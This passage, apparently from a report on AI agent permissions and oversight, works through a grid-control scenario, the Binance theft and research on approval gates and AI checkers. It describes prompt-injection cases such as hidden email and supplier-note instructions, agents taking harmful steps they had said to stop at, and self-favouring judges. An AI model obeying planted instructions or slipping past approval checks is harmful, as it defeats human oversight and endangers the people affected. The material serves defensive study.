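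The rule also allows an agent to pass on all its permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* describes a 2026 experiment that trained a main agent to hand out less access. In one case, the agent had to judge whether satellite pictures justified a reported boundary change. It gave the picture, survey and legal analysts only the tools and files each needed, and still completed the task. The untrained model had given them broader access. This case shows that such training can work, but not how often, and a fixed limit at the gate remains the safer protection.

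Agents can pass on a misunderstanding even when permissions are narrowed perfectly at each step. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent will accept any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so that a small error by the first agent spreads to all the others. If the load agent confuses the northern line with the southern, the switching agent will receive a narrow, valid token for the wrong breaker. The researchers want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a human to confirm them.

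### What four designs guarantee

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the check at the tool call. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, for instance that a message may go only to Alice, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the calls $P$ that the old rules allow with the calls $P'$ that the new ones would allow. Progent applies the change automatically if

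$$P' \subseteq P$$

and any expansion needs approval. In their example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email. The list turns out to require reading other emails and posting a summary to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs approval for new permissions. When it learns the user's Slack name, the rule narrows to that recipient without troubling anyone. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this deceives the model that writes the rules, the solver will recognise the new permission as an expansion.

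On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful as before. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a small burden. It might be a large one in a busy control room. If there were 600 rule changes an hour, 6% would be 36 requests, more than one engineer could review properly.

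Progent guarantees only that permissions will not grow without approval. If the initial rules are too generous, it will still enforce them. An operator can also set it to approve every expansion automatically, and the guarantee then provides very little protection.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for controlling which agents may contact one another. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and set a policy on who may contact each one. To contact another agent, an agent first requests a one-time key from the Provider. If the policy allows it, the two agents use the key to set up a shared secret, and the receiving agent issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. The agents then communicate directly. When the token runs out, the first agent must request another key, and the Provider checks the policy again.

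With longer-lived tokens, agents contact the Provider less often, but an attacker who takes over an agent has more time to act. Syros and colleagues tested the system on scheduling meetings, submitting expenses and writing documents together, with agents in several parts of the world. They report minimal overhead and no loss in completed tasks. They assessed security by analysing the protocol, assuming that the Provider follows the rules, that nobody has stolen a user's login and that only verified humans can register agents. The system does not prevent an attacker from persuading a user to add a hostile agent to the policy.

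SAGA also assumes that every agent has a public internet address. Its designers had personal devices in mind. A distributor keeps its control network off the public internet, so it would have to adapt the system. The operator would also still need a policy gate, because permission to contact an agent doesn't determine what that agent should do with a request.

El Helou and colleagues (2025) concentrate on issuing permissions. Their system, as described in Zhou and Zhang's survey, compares the meaning of a task with the meaning of the available scopes and issues a token that contains only the matches. This saves an administrator from listing permissions for every task, but a bad match produces a valid token with the wrong permissions. CAPMAS, a 2026 design in the same survey, combines matching by meaning with macaroons, whose signatures stop later agents from adding permissions but cannot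 correct a mistake in the first match.

A custodian keeps the credential away from the agent. In SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang also describe, the user approves a standard description of one operation. The custodian checks that approval and performs the matching operation with a credential that only it holds. The executor in the substation serves the same function. If a custodian had held the token in the Railway incident, the agent would not have found it.

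| Design | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | The set of allowed tool calls never grows without approval | Sound first rules, a careful approver, correct descriptions of the tools |
| SAGA | Only agents that the owner's policy admits can get a token, for a limited time and number of requests | An honest Provider, secure user accounts |
| Matching by meaning | The token contains only the scopes that the system matched to the task | A correct match, and services that enforce the scopes |
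| Custodian | The agent cannot use the credential directly | No other route to the equipment, and a description that covers the whole operation |

The designs complement each other. For breakers the custodian matters most, because it still protects the credential when the agent's model has been misled. The custodian is also the most valuable target, since an attacker who controls it can use every credential it holds.

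### Withdrawing a grant

At 10:30 a crew reports that it needs to work on the line, and Ruiz withdraws the grant, but the agent may not lose its permissions immediately. The gate may store recent decisions to save time, and if it keeps each one for five minutes, it could still accept a repeated request at 10:34. A token that the gate can verify on its own creates a longer delay, because the gate does not need to contact the issuing service before the token expires. Checking with the service on every request removes this delay, but each check takes time and fails if the connection fails. A distributor might accept a short delay for sensor readings and require a fresh check for every breaker command.

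The switching and forecasting agents may still be running, too. With macaroons, the gate can reject every token that carries the identifier "task 31", whichever agent holds it. Withdrawing one branch of the chain takes more care, because two tasks may share an agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a 2026 design that records delegations as a graph and withdraws individual links. A shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent path of valid authority still leads to it. If the forecasting agent also serves a storm-planning task, cancelling task 31 should not stop the storm planning.

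Losing permissions does not erase what an agent has already read. Zhou and Zhang note that stored results can remain after an agent loses access to their source, so the operator needs separate rules for using and sharing them. The operator cannot recall information that has already reached an outside recipient.

An approval may no longer be valid by the time a queued command is sent. If the executor checked a command at 10:20 and scheduled it for 10:45, it has to check the grant again before sending the command. Withdrawing the agent's credential does not cancel a command that has already been sent, and only the receiving equipment can stop it. If the reply is lost, withdrawal prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one worked. Zhou and Zhang would keep the command's share of the task's limit reserved until someone establishes whether it worked.

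Withdrawing an agent's permissions can also leave equipment halfway through a procedure, so the operator should decide beforehand who will make it safe. Microsoft advises companies to rehearse disabling an agent and replacing its credentials, as they would test any other feature. It warns against sharing one secret among several agents because that makes withdrawal slow and incomplete.

### The Binance theft

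In October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, partly by using the company's own AI tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* summarises the report that Binance published on 3 November. The attackers compromised one engineer's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, through which they took over the computers of two engineers who worked on the company's wallets. One of these two engineers had a token for deploying software. On 29 October the attackers used stolen credentials to install their own program, and the transfers began that evening.

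This looks like a confused deputy. If the tool could reach the other two computers and the first engineer could not, it gave the attackers access they lacked. In that case, limiting the tool to its user's permissions would have stopped them there. But the published accounts do not explain how the attackers misused the tool or what permissions it had. Binance's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", could also describe a tool that the attackers had taken over completely, which is a different problem.

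The public evidence about the tool comes almost entirely from Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, which North Korea denies, according to iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, but the attribution doesn't establish what the tool did. Press accounts also differ on what the attackers took over. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reported that they gained control of two engineers' wallets, whereas Infosecurity Magazine and iTnews describe the engineers' computers, which fits the later steps better. Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, said the new element was the use of Binance's own AI tool. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, he lists reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions among the parts of the attack that needed no language model.

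Those permissions probably mattered more than the AI tool. The attackers used the credentials up to nine days after stealing them. A one-hour token would have expired by then, although they might have obtained a new one from the same computer. Requiring a second person to approve each deployment would have been another obstacle.

Binance's wallet-signing service is a clearer case of a confused deputy. According to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, the attackers gained access to the service and started transfers outside the normal withdrawal process. As custodian, the service had the power to sign for the wallets, and it signed transfers that Binance had not authorised. A custodian that keeps keys away from users also needs to check that an approval matches each operation.

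Binance then had trouble revoking the permissions. It suspended withdrawals and helped freeze about $2.85 billion, but the attackers had already recorded permissions on the Ethereum blockchain that let a program they controlled move funds from a Binance wallet. Those permissions did not depend on Binance's systems, so switching off its wallet services did not cancel them. iTnews reports that Binance had to build new revocation procedures during the attack, which slowed its response. The last unauthorised transfer had been waiting in a queue and went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. Binance revoked the permissions at 00:10.

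## Human approval: what it covers and how often it catches errors

Ruiz's grant lets the substation agent propose opening breaker 3, but Ruiz still has to approve the command. Suppose the request says only "Open breaker 3 to relieve transformer?" Ruiz cannot tell whether breaker 4 has already closed, how many customers would lose power if it hasn't, or whether the transformer is hot.

### What the approver needs to see

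A useful approval request would show the exact command, its expected effect, whether it is reversible and the evidence for it. A request to open breaker 3 might state that breaker 4 is closed, no customer should lose power, no crew has registered on the line, and the control room can close breaker 3 again within a minute. The gate should take these facts from the network's own systems, not from the agent.

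Approval prompts don't always explain what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed the user a command but not how it would affect the files. For example, a user who approves running a set-up script also approves every command in it, even if the prompt doesn't show them.

An approver who sees only the latest step can also miss that a series of permitted steps adds up to a forbidden one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file with an ordinary name. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

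Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
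| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's restriction verbatim, a one- or two-sentence explanation of what the action would do given the earlier steps, and links to the events behind that explanation. Every fact on the screen is also in the full log.

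Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Participants still approved nearly one in four unsafe requests with the last screen. Half the requests they judged were unsafe, and an engineer who sees one bad request in several hundred will probably be less alert.

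The facts on the approver's screen come from a recorder that logs the agent's actions and tracks which data went into each file, not from the agent's own account. In a separate test, the monitoring system detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so the approver would have had no warning about roughly one in ten.

Adding the agent's explanation can undo the benefit of independent evidence. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a trusted approval card protected a simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote only when the system withheld the agent's explanation. If engineers want the agent's reasons, the screen could show those reasons separately, after the recorded facts.

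### Which actions need approval

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it. The gate checks a banned list first and a low-risk list second, and refers everything else, so an action that nobody thought to classify reaches a person. A distributor might sort its actions like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
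|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Change how often a sensor reports: allow | Email a routine status report to a listed contractor: allow, and check a sample later |
| High impact | Open a breaker on a line with a working backup: ask an engineer | Close a breaker on a line where a crew is registered: refuse |

Reversing a command does not always reverse its consequences. The control room can restore power within a minute, but that may be too late for a patient at home whose breathing machine has stopped. The gate will also hold up safe work if the categories are too broad, but if they are too narrow, someone will have to spend much of their time updating them.

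*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission screens could show whether an action is recoverable. Reviewers could then spend more time on the actions they cannot correct afterwards.

The agent must not decide which of its actions need approval. An agent misled by a hostile email may classify a dangerous command as routine, and an agent that recognises the danger may still go ahead. *SEAM* (2026) compares what models answered when asked whether to stop or proceed at a harmful step with what they did as agents on the same computer task. Across five model configurations, models that answered "stop" still took the harmful step in 16% to 68% of runs. If approval had depended on the agent pausing to ask, nobody would have reviewed those steps.

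Engineers who know the equipment should therefore set the categories in advance, and the gate should apply them. Individual users may struggle to set them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so under most rules they would still have to decide on each action individually.

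### Whether the decision takes effect

Ruiz's decision is useful only if a refused command stops and an approved one finishes. Deng, Lu and colleagues tested both in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (November 2026), looking for failures in the model that requests the action, the framework that pauses the agent and restarts it after the decision, and the workflow that links the decision to the action.

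Deng and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 the same 100 retail cases, once with an approval and once with a refusal. None of the 300 refused actions ran, and the agents completed 293 of the 300 approved ones (97.7%). In one of the seven failures, the agent carried out one of two approved cancellations and then asked again about the other. In a larger set of 3,300 approved cases, 68 (about 2%) went unfinished.

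The frameworks caused more trouble. Deng and colleagues tested four approval designs:

- CrewAI lost 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the approvals but did not put the work back in its queue. It blocked all 672 refused actions, and a repair to its scheduling let all the approved ones finish.
- Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of two cancellations when a single combined reply approved both. This happened in all three tasks with every model. Sending the approvals separately avoided the problem.
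- Agno carried out a bank transfer whose approval depended on a minimum balance, although another payment had since reduced the balance too far. It also carried out a transfer that the user had withdrawn, because it ran the saved approval before processing the new message.
- Mastra passed a smaller test involving deletions, emails and payments.

The last test used 100 public workflows from n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. In 59 of them, Deng and colleagues could compare what happened after Approve and after Reject. Four of the 59 (6.8%) carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three never checked which answer the person had given, and the fourth recorded the rejected item as approved. All four would have passed an inspection that checked only for an approval step.

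Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose faults, and the CrewAI total includes repeats of the same 42 source requests under different conditions, so the figures do not measure how often approvals fail in ordinary use. They do indicate what an operator should test before connecting an agent to equipment. Someone should reject a command and check at the breaker that nothing moved, then approve a command and check that the breaker moved. In a plant, lost approvals matter as much as ignored refusals because, like a missing permission, they can leave a procedure half finished.

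### How often people catch errors

The largest recent experiment on human approval involves coding agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that rate alone does not show whether users check them carefully. To test how carefully they do, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

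Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual prompts with an automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. An engineer responsible for a live network would probably be more careful, but low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

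People caught more errors in studies where reviewing was their only job. Yan's participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of those seven. The share let through ranged from 24.2% to 55.0% with Hossain and colleagues' screens. Anthropic's testers missed far more, possibly because they were trying to write software while reviewing. A shift engineer who answers prompts while running the network is in a similar position.

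Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, can make reviewers miss errors even when they are not fatigued. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. That was too few cases for habit to have dulled their attention, and all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question such models. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

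Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the readers reason to trust the AI, but some later ones were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

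Specialists catch errors more often in some settings. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually spotted such statements, and together they and the model made fewer errors overall. For instance, one cardiologist noticed that the model had described a heart abnormality that the scan report did not mention.

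The cardiologists probably succeeded in part because they could compare the model's statement with the scan report. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, found that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. It also found that the AI's explanations do not reliably reduce this bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. For Ruiz, a live reading of breaker 4's position would be more useful than the agent's explanation for reporting it closed.

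None of these experiments took place in a control room. Operators there have long had a related problem, alarm fatigue, in which frequent alarms that need no action make them slower to respond to alarms that do. An agent's approval prompts would add to their workload.

### How long approvals take

Suppose the distributor's agents send Ruiz 400 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check:

$$400 \times 2 = 800 \text{ minutes} = 13 \text{ hours } 20 \text{ minutes}$$

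Ruiz has 72 seconds for each of the 400 requests if an eight-hour shift includes no other work. People using Hossain and colleagues' best screen typically took 33 seconds per request. At that speed, Ruiz could decide all 400 in less than four hours, but those people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Users who face too many prompts often turn them off. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A control room should not let its staff turn off prompts, but an engineer who approves every request without reading it also removes the check, and those approvals will look proper in the log.

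If the gate can safely allow 360 of the 400 requests, Ruiz has 40 left to review. These take 80 minutes at two minutes each, or six hours and 40 minutes at ten minutes each. Ruiz could use the extra eight minutes per request to check the network diagram or call the crew.

Approving a whole plan also reduces the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agent products that ask for one decision on a plan before the work starts. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they read plans more carefully, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. Ruiz could approve "close breaker 4, confirm that it carries the load, then open breaker 3" as one procedure, and the gate would hold the agent to that order. Seeing the steps together also makes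 it easier to notice a missing one.

### Checking a sample afterwards

For some work, an operator can replace prior approval with later checks on a sample. Utah is testing this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 the state let an AI app from Nolla Health, a New York company, start prescribing eight acne medicines that patients apply to the skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) sets out three stages:

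| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Afterwards, every week, for every prescription |
| 3 | All later patients | Afterwards, every month, for at least 10% of prescriptions |

HealthDay mentions one physician in the first stage, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription. The app does not advance to the next stage automatically. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the reviewing physicians must agree with at least 95% of the app's prescriptions, and the app must never miss a "hard stop", a rule that sends an unsuitable patient, such as someone who is pregnant, to a physician. A severe adverse event returns every case to prior review.

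A trial of 100 cases is a weak test of a 95% agreement target. If physicians would disagree with 8% of the app's prescriptions in the long run, the app would still have about an 18% chance of meeting the target. Utah set a longer trial for another company, Legion Health, whose AI handles prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on 250 requests reviewed beforehand, then more than 99% on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. Monthly sampling begins only after the AI meets both targets.

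How much a sample reveals depends on its size. If a proportion $p$ of cases contain an error and a reviewer checks $n$ cases at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

This assumes that errors occur independently and that the reviewer recognises each one.

| Cases checked | Chance of finding an error at a 1% error rate | At a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
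| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Reviewing a fixed percentage of prescriptions therefore protects patients unevenly. If Nolla's app wrote 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 20 cases and would probably miss a 1% error rate. At 3,000 a month, the sample would contain 300 cases and would almost certainly reveal it. A minimum number of reviewed cases would be a better rule for a small service.

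Even the larger sample would miss most individual mistakes. If 3,000 prescriptions had a 1% error rate, about 30 would be wrong, and reviewers checking 300 would see about three of them. Automation bias further lowers the odds of catching an error. If reviewers recognise only half the errors they see, they would flag about 0.5% of the cases they check, and a sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of revealing a problem.

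Checking a sample of a system's decisions can show that it makes too many mistakes, but cannot prevent any particular one. That is tolerable for an acne cream, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The Utah office applies the same reasoning when it chooses what to test, and requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm and is harder to undo. By this reasoning, a distributor could check only a sample of its agent's sensor readings and status reports, but not of its commands to close breakers on lines where people may be working.

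### Fewer approvals or all of them

The argument for fewer approvals is that people have limited attention, and the argument for more is that any sorting system will sometimes wave through a dangerous action. A simple comparison shows what separates them. Let $c_{\text{all}}$ be the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer catches when checking everything. If the gate instead refers only some actions, let $s$ be the share of dangerous ones it refers and $c_{\text{few}}$ the share of those that the reviewer catches. Reviewing fewer actions catches more of the dangerous ones when

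$$s \times c_{\text{few}} > c_{\text{all}}$$

Anthropic's testers caught 17% of dangerous actions early in a session and about 5% late in one. If fewer prompts kept reviewers at 17%, the gate would have to refer only about 30% of the dangerous actions for them to catch more than tired reviewers who check everything. For more careful reviewers, who catch 80% when checking everything and 90% with a shorter list, the gate would have to refer at least 89%. An operator should therefore measure how often its own reviewers catch dangerous actions, for instance by adding harmless test requests to the queue, before deciding how much to automate.

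Fewer prompts do not guarantee closer attention. In Yan's study, participants who wrote their own rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet about 60% of the actions beyond the user's request went ahead, compared with 40.3% for people asked to approve every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the difference. People may have assumed their rules had already dealt with the risk.

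Utah's medical licensing board and a consumer group object to reduced review on other grounds. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state about Doctronic, an earlier pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and warned that the AI would authorise refills without adequate clinical oversight. The state refused to suspend the pilot but removed two drugs from its list. Public Citizen (2026), the consumer group, argued that pilots of this kind make human review "episodic rather than continuous". A licensed professional who approves each prescription can also be held responsible for it, but one who checks a tenth of them a month later cannot stop the rest.

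That objection is strongest where a mistake can't be undone, and there the number of dangerous actions should determine the number of approvals, whatever the workload. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, although its automatic check blocked 89% of the commands that its testers mostly approved. This is practical for a substation, because breaker commands are few compared with sensor readings. If Ruiz can set aside four hours a shift for reviews and each command takes ten minutes, the limit is 24 commands per shift. When the agents propose more than that, the distributor should delay the extra commands or bring in another engineer.

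## AI agents that check other AI agents

A distributor that is short of engineers could have a second AI agent approve some commands. Suppose the load agent proposes opening breaker 3 because a maintenance note lists the northern line as ready to take the load, but the note is a week out of date. The checking agent reads the same note and approves. The log shows that one party proposed the command and another approved it, but the checking agent had no way to discover the mistake.

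A checking agent should count as a second party only if the agent it checks cannot control its answer and it has a reasonable chance of catching that agent's mistakes. Grouping each agent with whoever started it or can instruct it, and counting the group as one party, addresses the first condition. The chance of catching mistakes depends largely on what the two agents have in common.

### What two agents may share

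*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) treats independence as a property of a pair of agents, so a checker may be independent of one agent and closely tied to another. Independence is also a matter of degree, since models from two developers may have learned from much the same public text.

| What the agents share | What can get past both |
|---|---|
| Model | Misreadings this model tends to make, and deceptive text that works on it |
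| Developer | Habits from the same training methods, and a faulty update that reaches both at once |
| Training data | Common misconceptions, and false material that someone planted in public sources |
| Instructions | A mistake in the rules, such as a wrong load limit for the northern line |
| Context | An outdated note, a hidden instruction, or a persuasive but wrong explanation from the agent under review |
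| Credentials | A thief who steals one credential and can then both propose and approve |
| Operator | An administrator who can reconfigure both agents, or a manager who puts speed first |

Buying the checker's model from another developer deals with only the first two rows. The operator can separate context and credentials itself, usually at less cost. Mistakes in the rules are harder to catch because, as Ghanem points out, a checker that compares work with a written specification cannot detect errors in the specification itself.

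### How often both checkers miss an error

Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of errors that two checkers miss. The chance that both miss the same error is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and only $pq$ remains. The other term measures how much more often the misses coincide than chance would predict. If each has a miss rate of 10% and the correlation is 0.5, the probability that both miss is $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5%, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

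| Each checker misses | Both miss, $\rho = 0$ | Both miss, $\rho = 0.1$ | Both miss, $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of errors | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| 1% of errors | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% |

When two checkers tend to miss the same errors, adding the second helps less, even if both are accurate. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, the second checker only about halves the number of missed errors, whether each checker misses 10% or 1% of them. If the misses were independent, it would cut the number by a factor of ten at a 10% miss rate and a hundred at 1%.

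The formula also works for an agent and its checker, with $p$ as the agent's error rate and $q$ as the checker's miss rate. Ghanem proposes a simple test for such a pair:

$$R = \frac{\text{checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors}}{\text{checker's miss rate on errors from elsewhere}}$$

If the checker misses 30% of the load agent's own errors but only 10% of errors that engineers planted, the ratio of the two miss rates, $R$, is 3. A value of 1 indicates that the checker's errors are independent of the load agent's. A higher value suggests that the two agents share blind spots, although the load agent's own errors may be subtler than the planted ones. Giving both sets of errors to an unrelated checker would help distinguish these explanations.

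The test needs many errors. Out of 200, two checkers that each miss 10% would miss about two of the same errors if their misses were independent, and about eleven if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. With 20 errors, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 1.1, a difference too small to detect.

### How similar models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their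 developers and architectures differed.

These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of $\rho$. They matter most for a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's, since a shared mistake then looks like confirmation. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own developer.

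*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) directly measured the correlation between the errors of 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. Their average errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or between 0.6 and 0.7 when extreme values counted for less. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families, so switching to another family would probably have helped little. Running the same model again averages out its random variation but not the error it shares with other models.

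A second opinion can be useful even when its errors are correlated with the first. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

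The benefit of voting depends on which models take part. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all the programs, the figure was below 30%.

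Some checkers make quite different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as checkers of agents' work. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Low overlap alone does not prove independence, because overlap also depends on how often each model errs. Because results vary, an operator needs to test its own pair of models on its own commands rather than rely on a correlation from someone else's benchmark.

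Changing how the checker works can also reduce shared errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated each requirement into formal logic twice. Using a different formal language for the second translation reduced the rate of identical errors from 25.2% to 21.9% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

### Models that judge their own work

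A checker built on the same model may also favour the agent's output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had medical language models rank answers, including their own. Without being told who wrote which answer, every judge ranked its own more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding authorship is not a remedy. The preference may extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found it in nine of the twelve pairings of different models in the Qwen family.

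A model's verdict on an action also depends on where the action appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the same actions in a new conversation and as a continuation of the model's own work. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own earlier step. In one test, this made a model five times more likely to approve a code change that had followed a hidden malicious instruction. Telling the model that it had written the code was not enough to produce the effect.

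The bias was strongest when a model judged an action it had just generated, and weak or absent for actions by other models or people. Tests on a fixed set of examples can therefore make a checker look more reliable than it will be in use. An operator should test the checker on the live agent's actions and start a new session for every check. A new session may not find many more errors, though. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in new sessions with reviews in the original conversation and found only a small difference, which could have been due to chance.

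### What a checking agent can add

The main arguments for AI checkers are speed and coverage. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that coding agents produce more code than people can thoroughly review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI says that sessions using the system stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. The reviewer checks only requests to cross the boundary, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the system does not guarantee security.

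Whether a review improves the work depends on which model reviews which. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
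| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's programs but broke thirteen that had worked. An approver that can only accept or refuse could not break working programs, though it could refuse good work. Claude's review of GPT-5.5 added about 25 cents and 74 seconds per problem. At that price, checking 400 requests a day would cost about $100. However, Claude working alone was cheaper than the pair and slightly more accurate.

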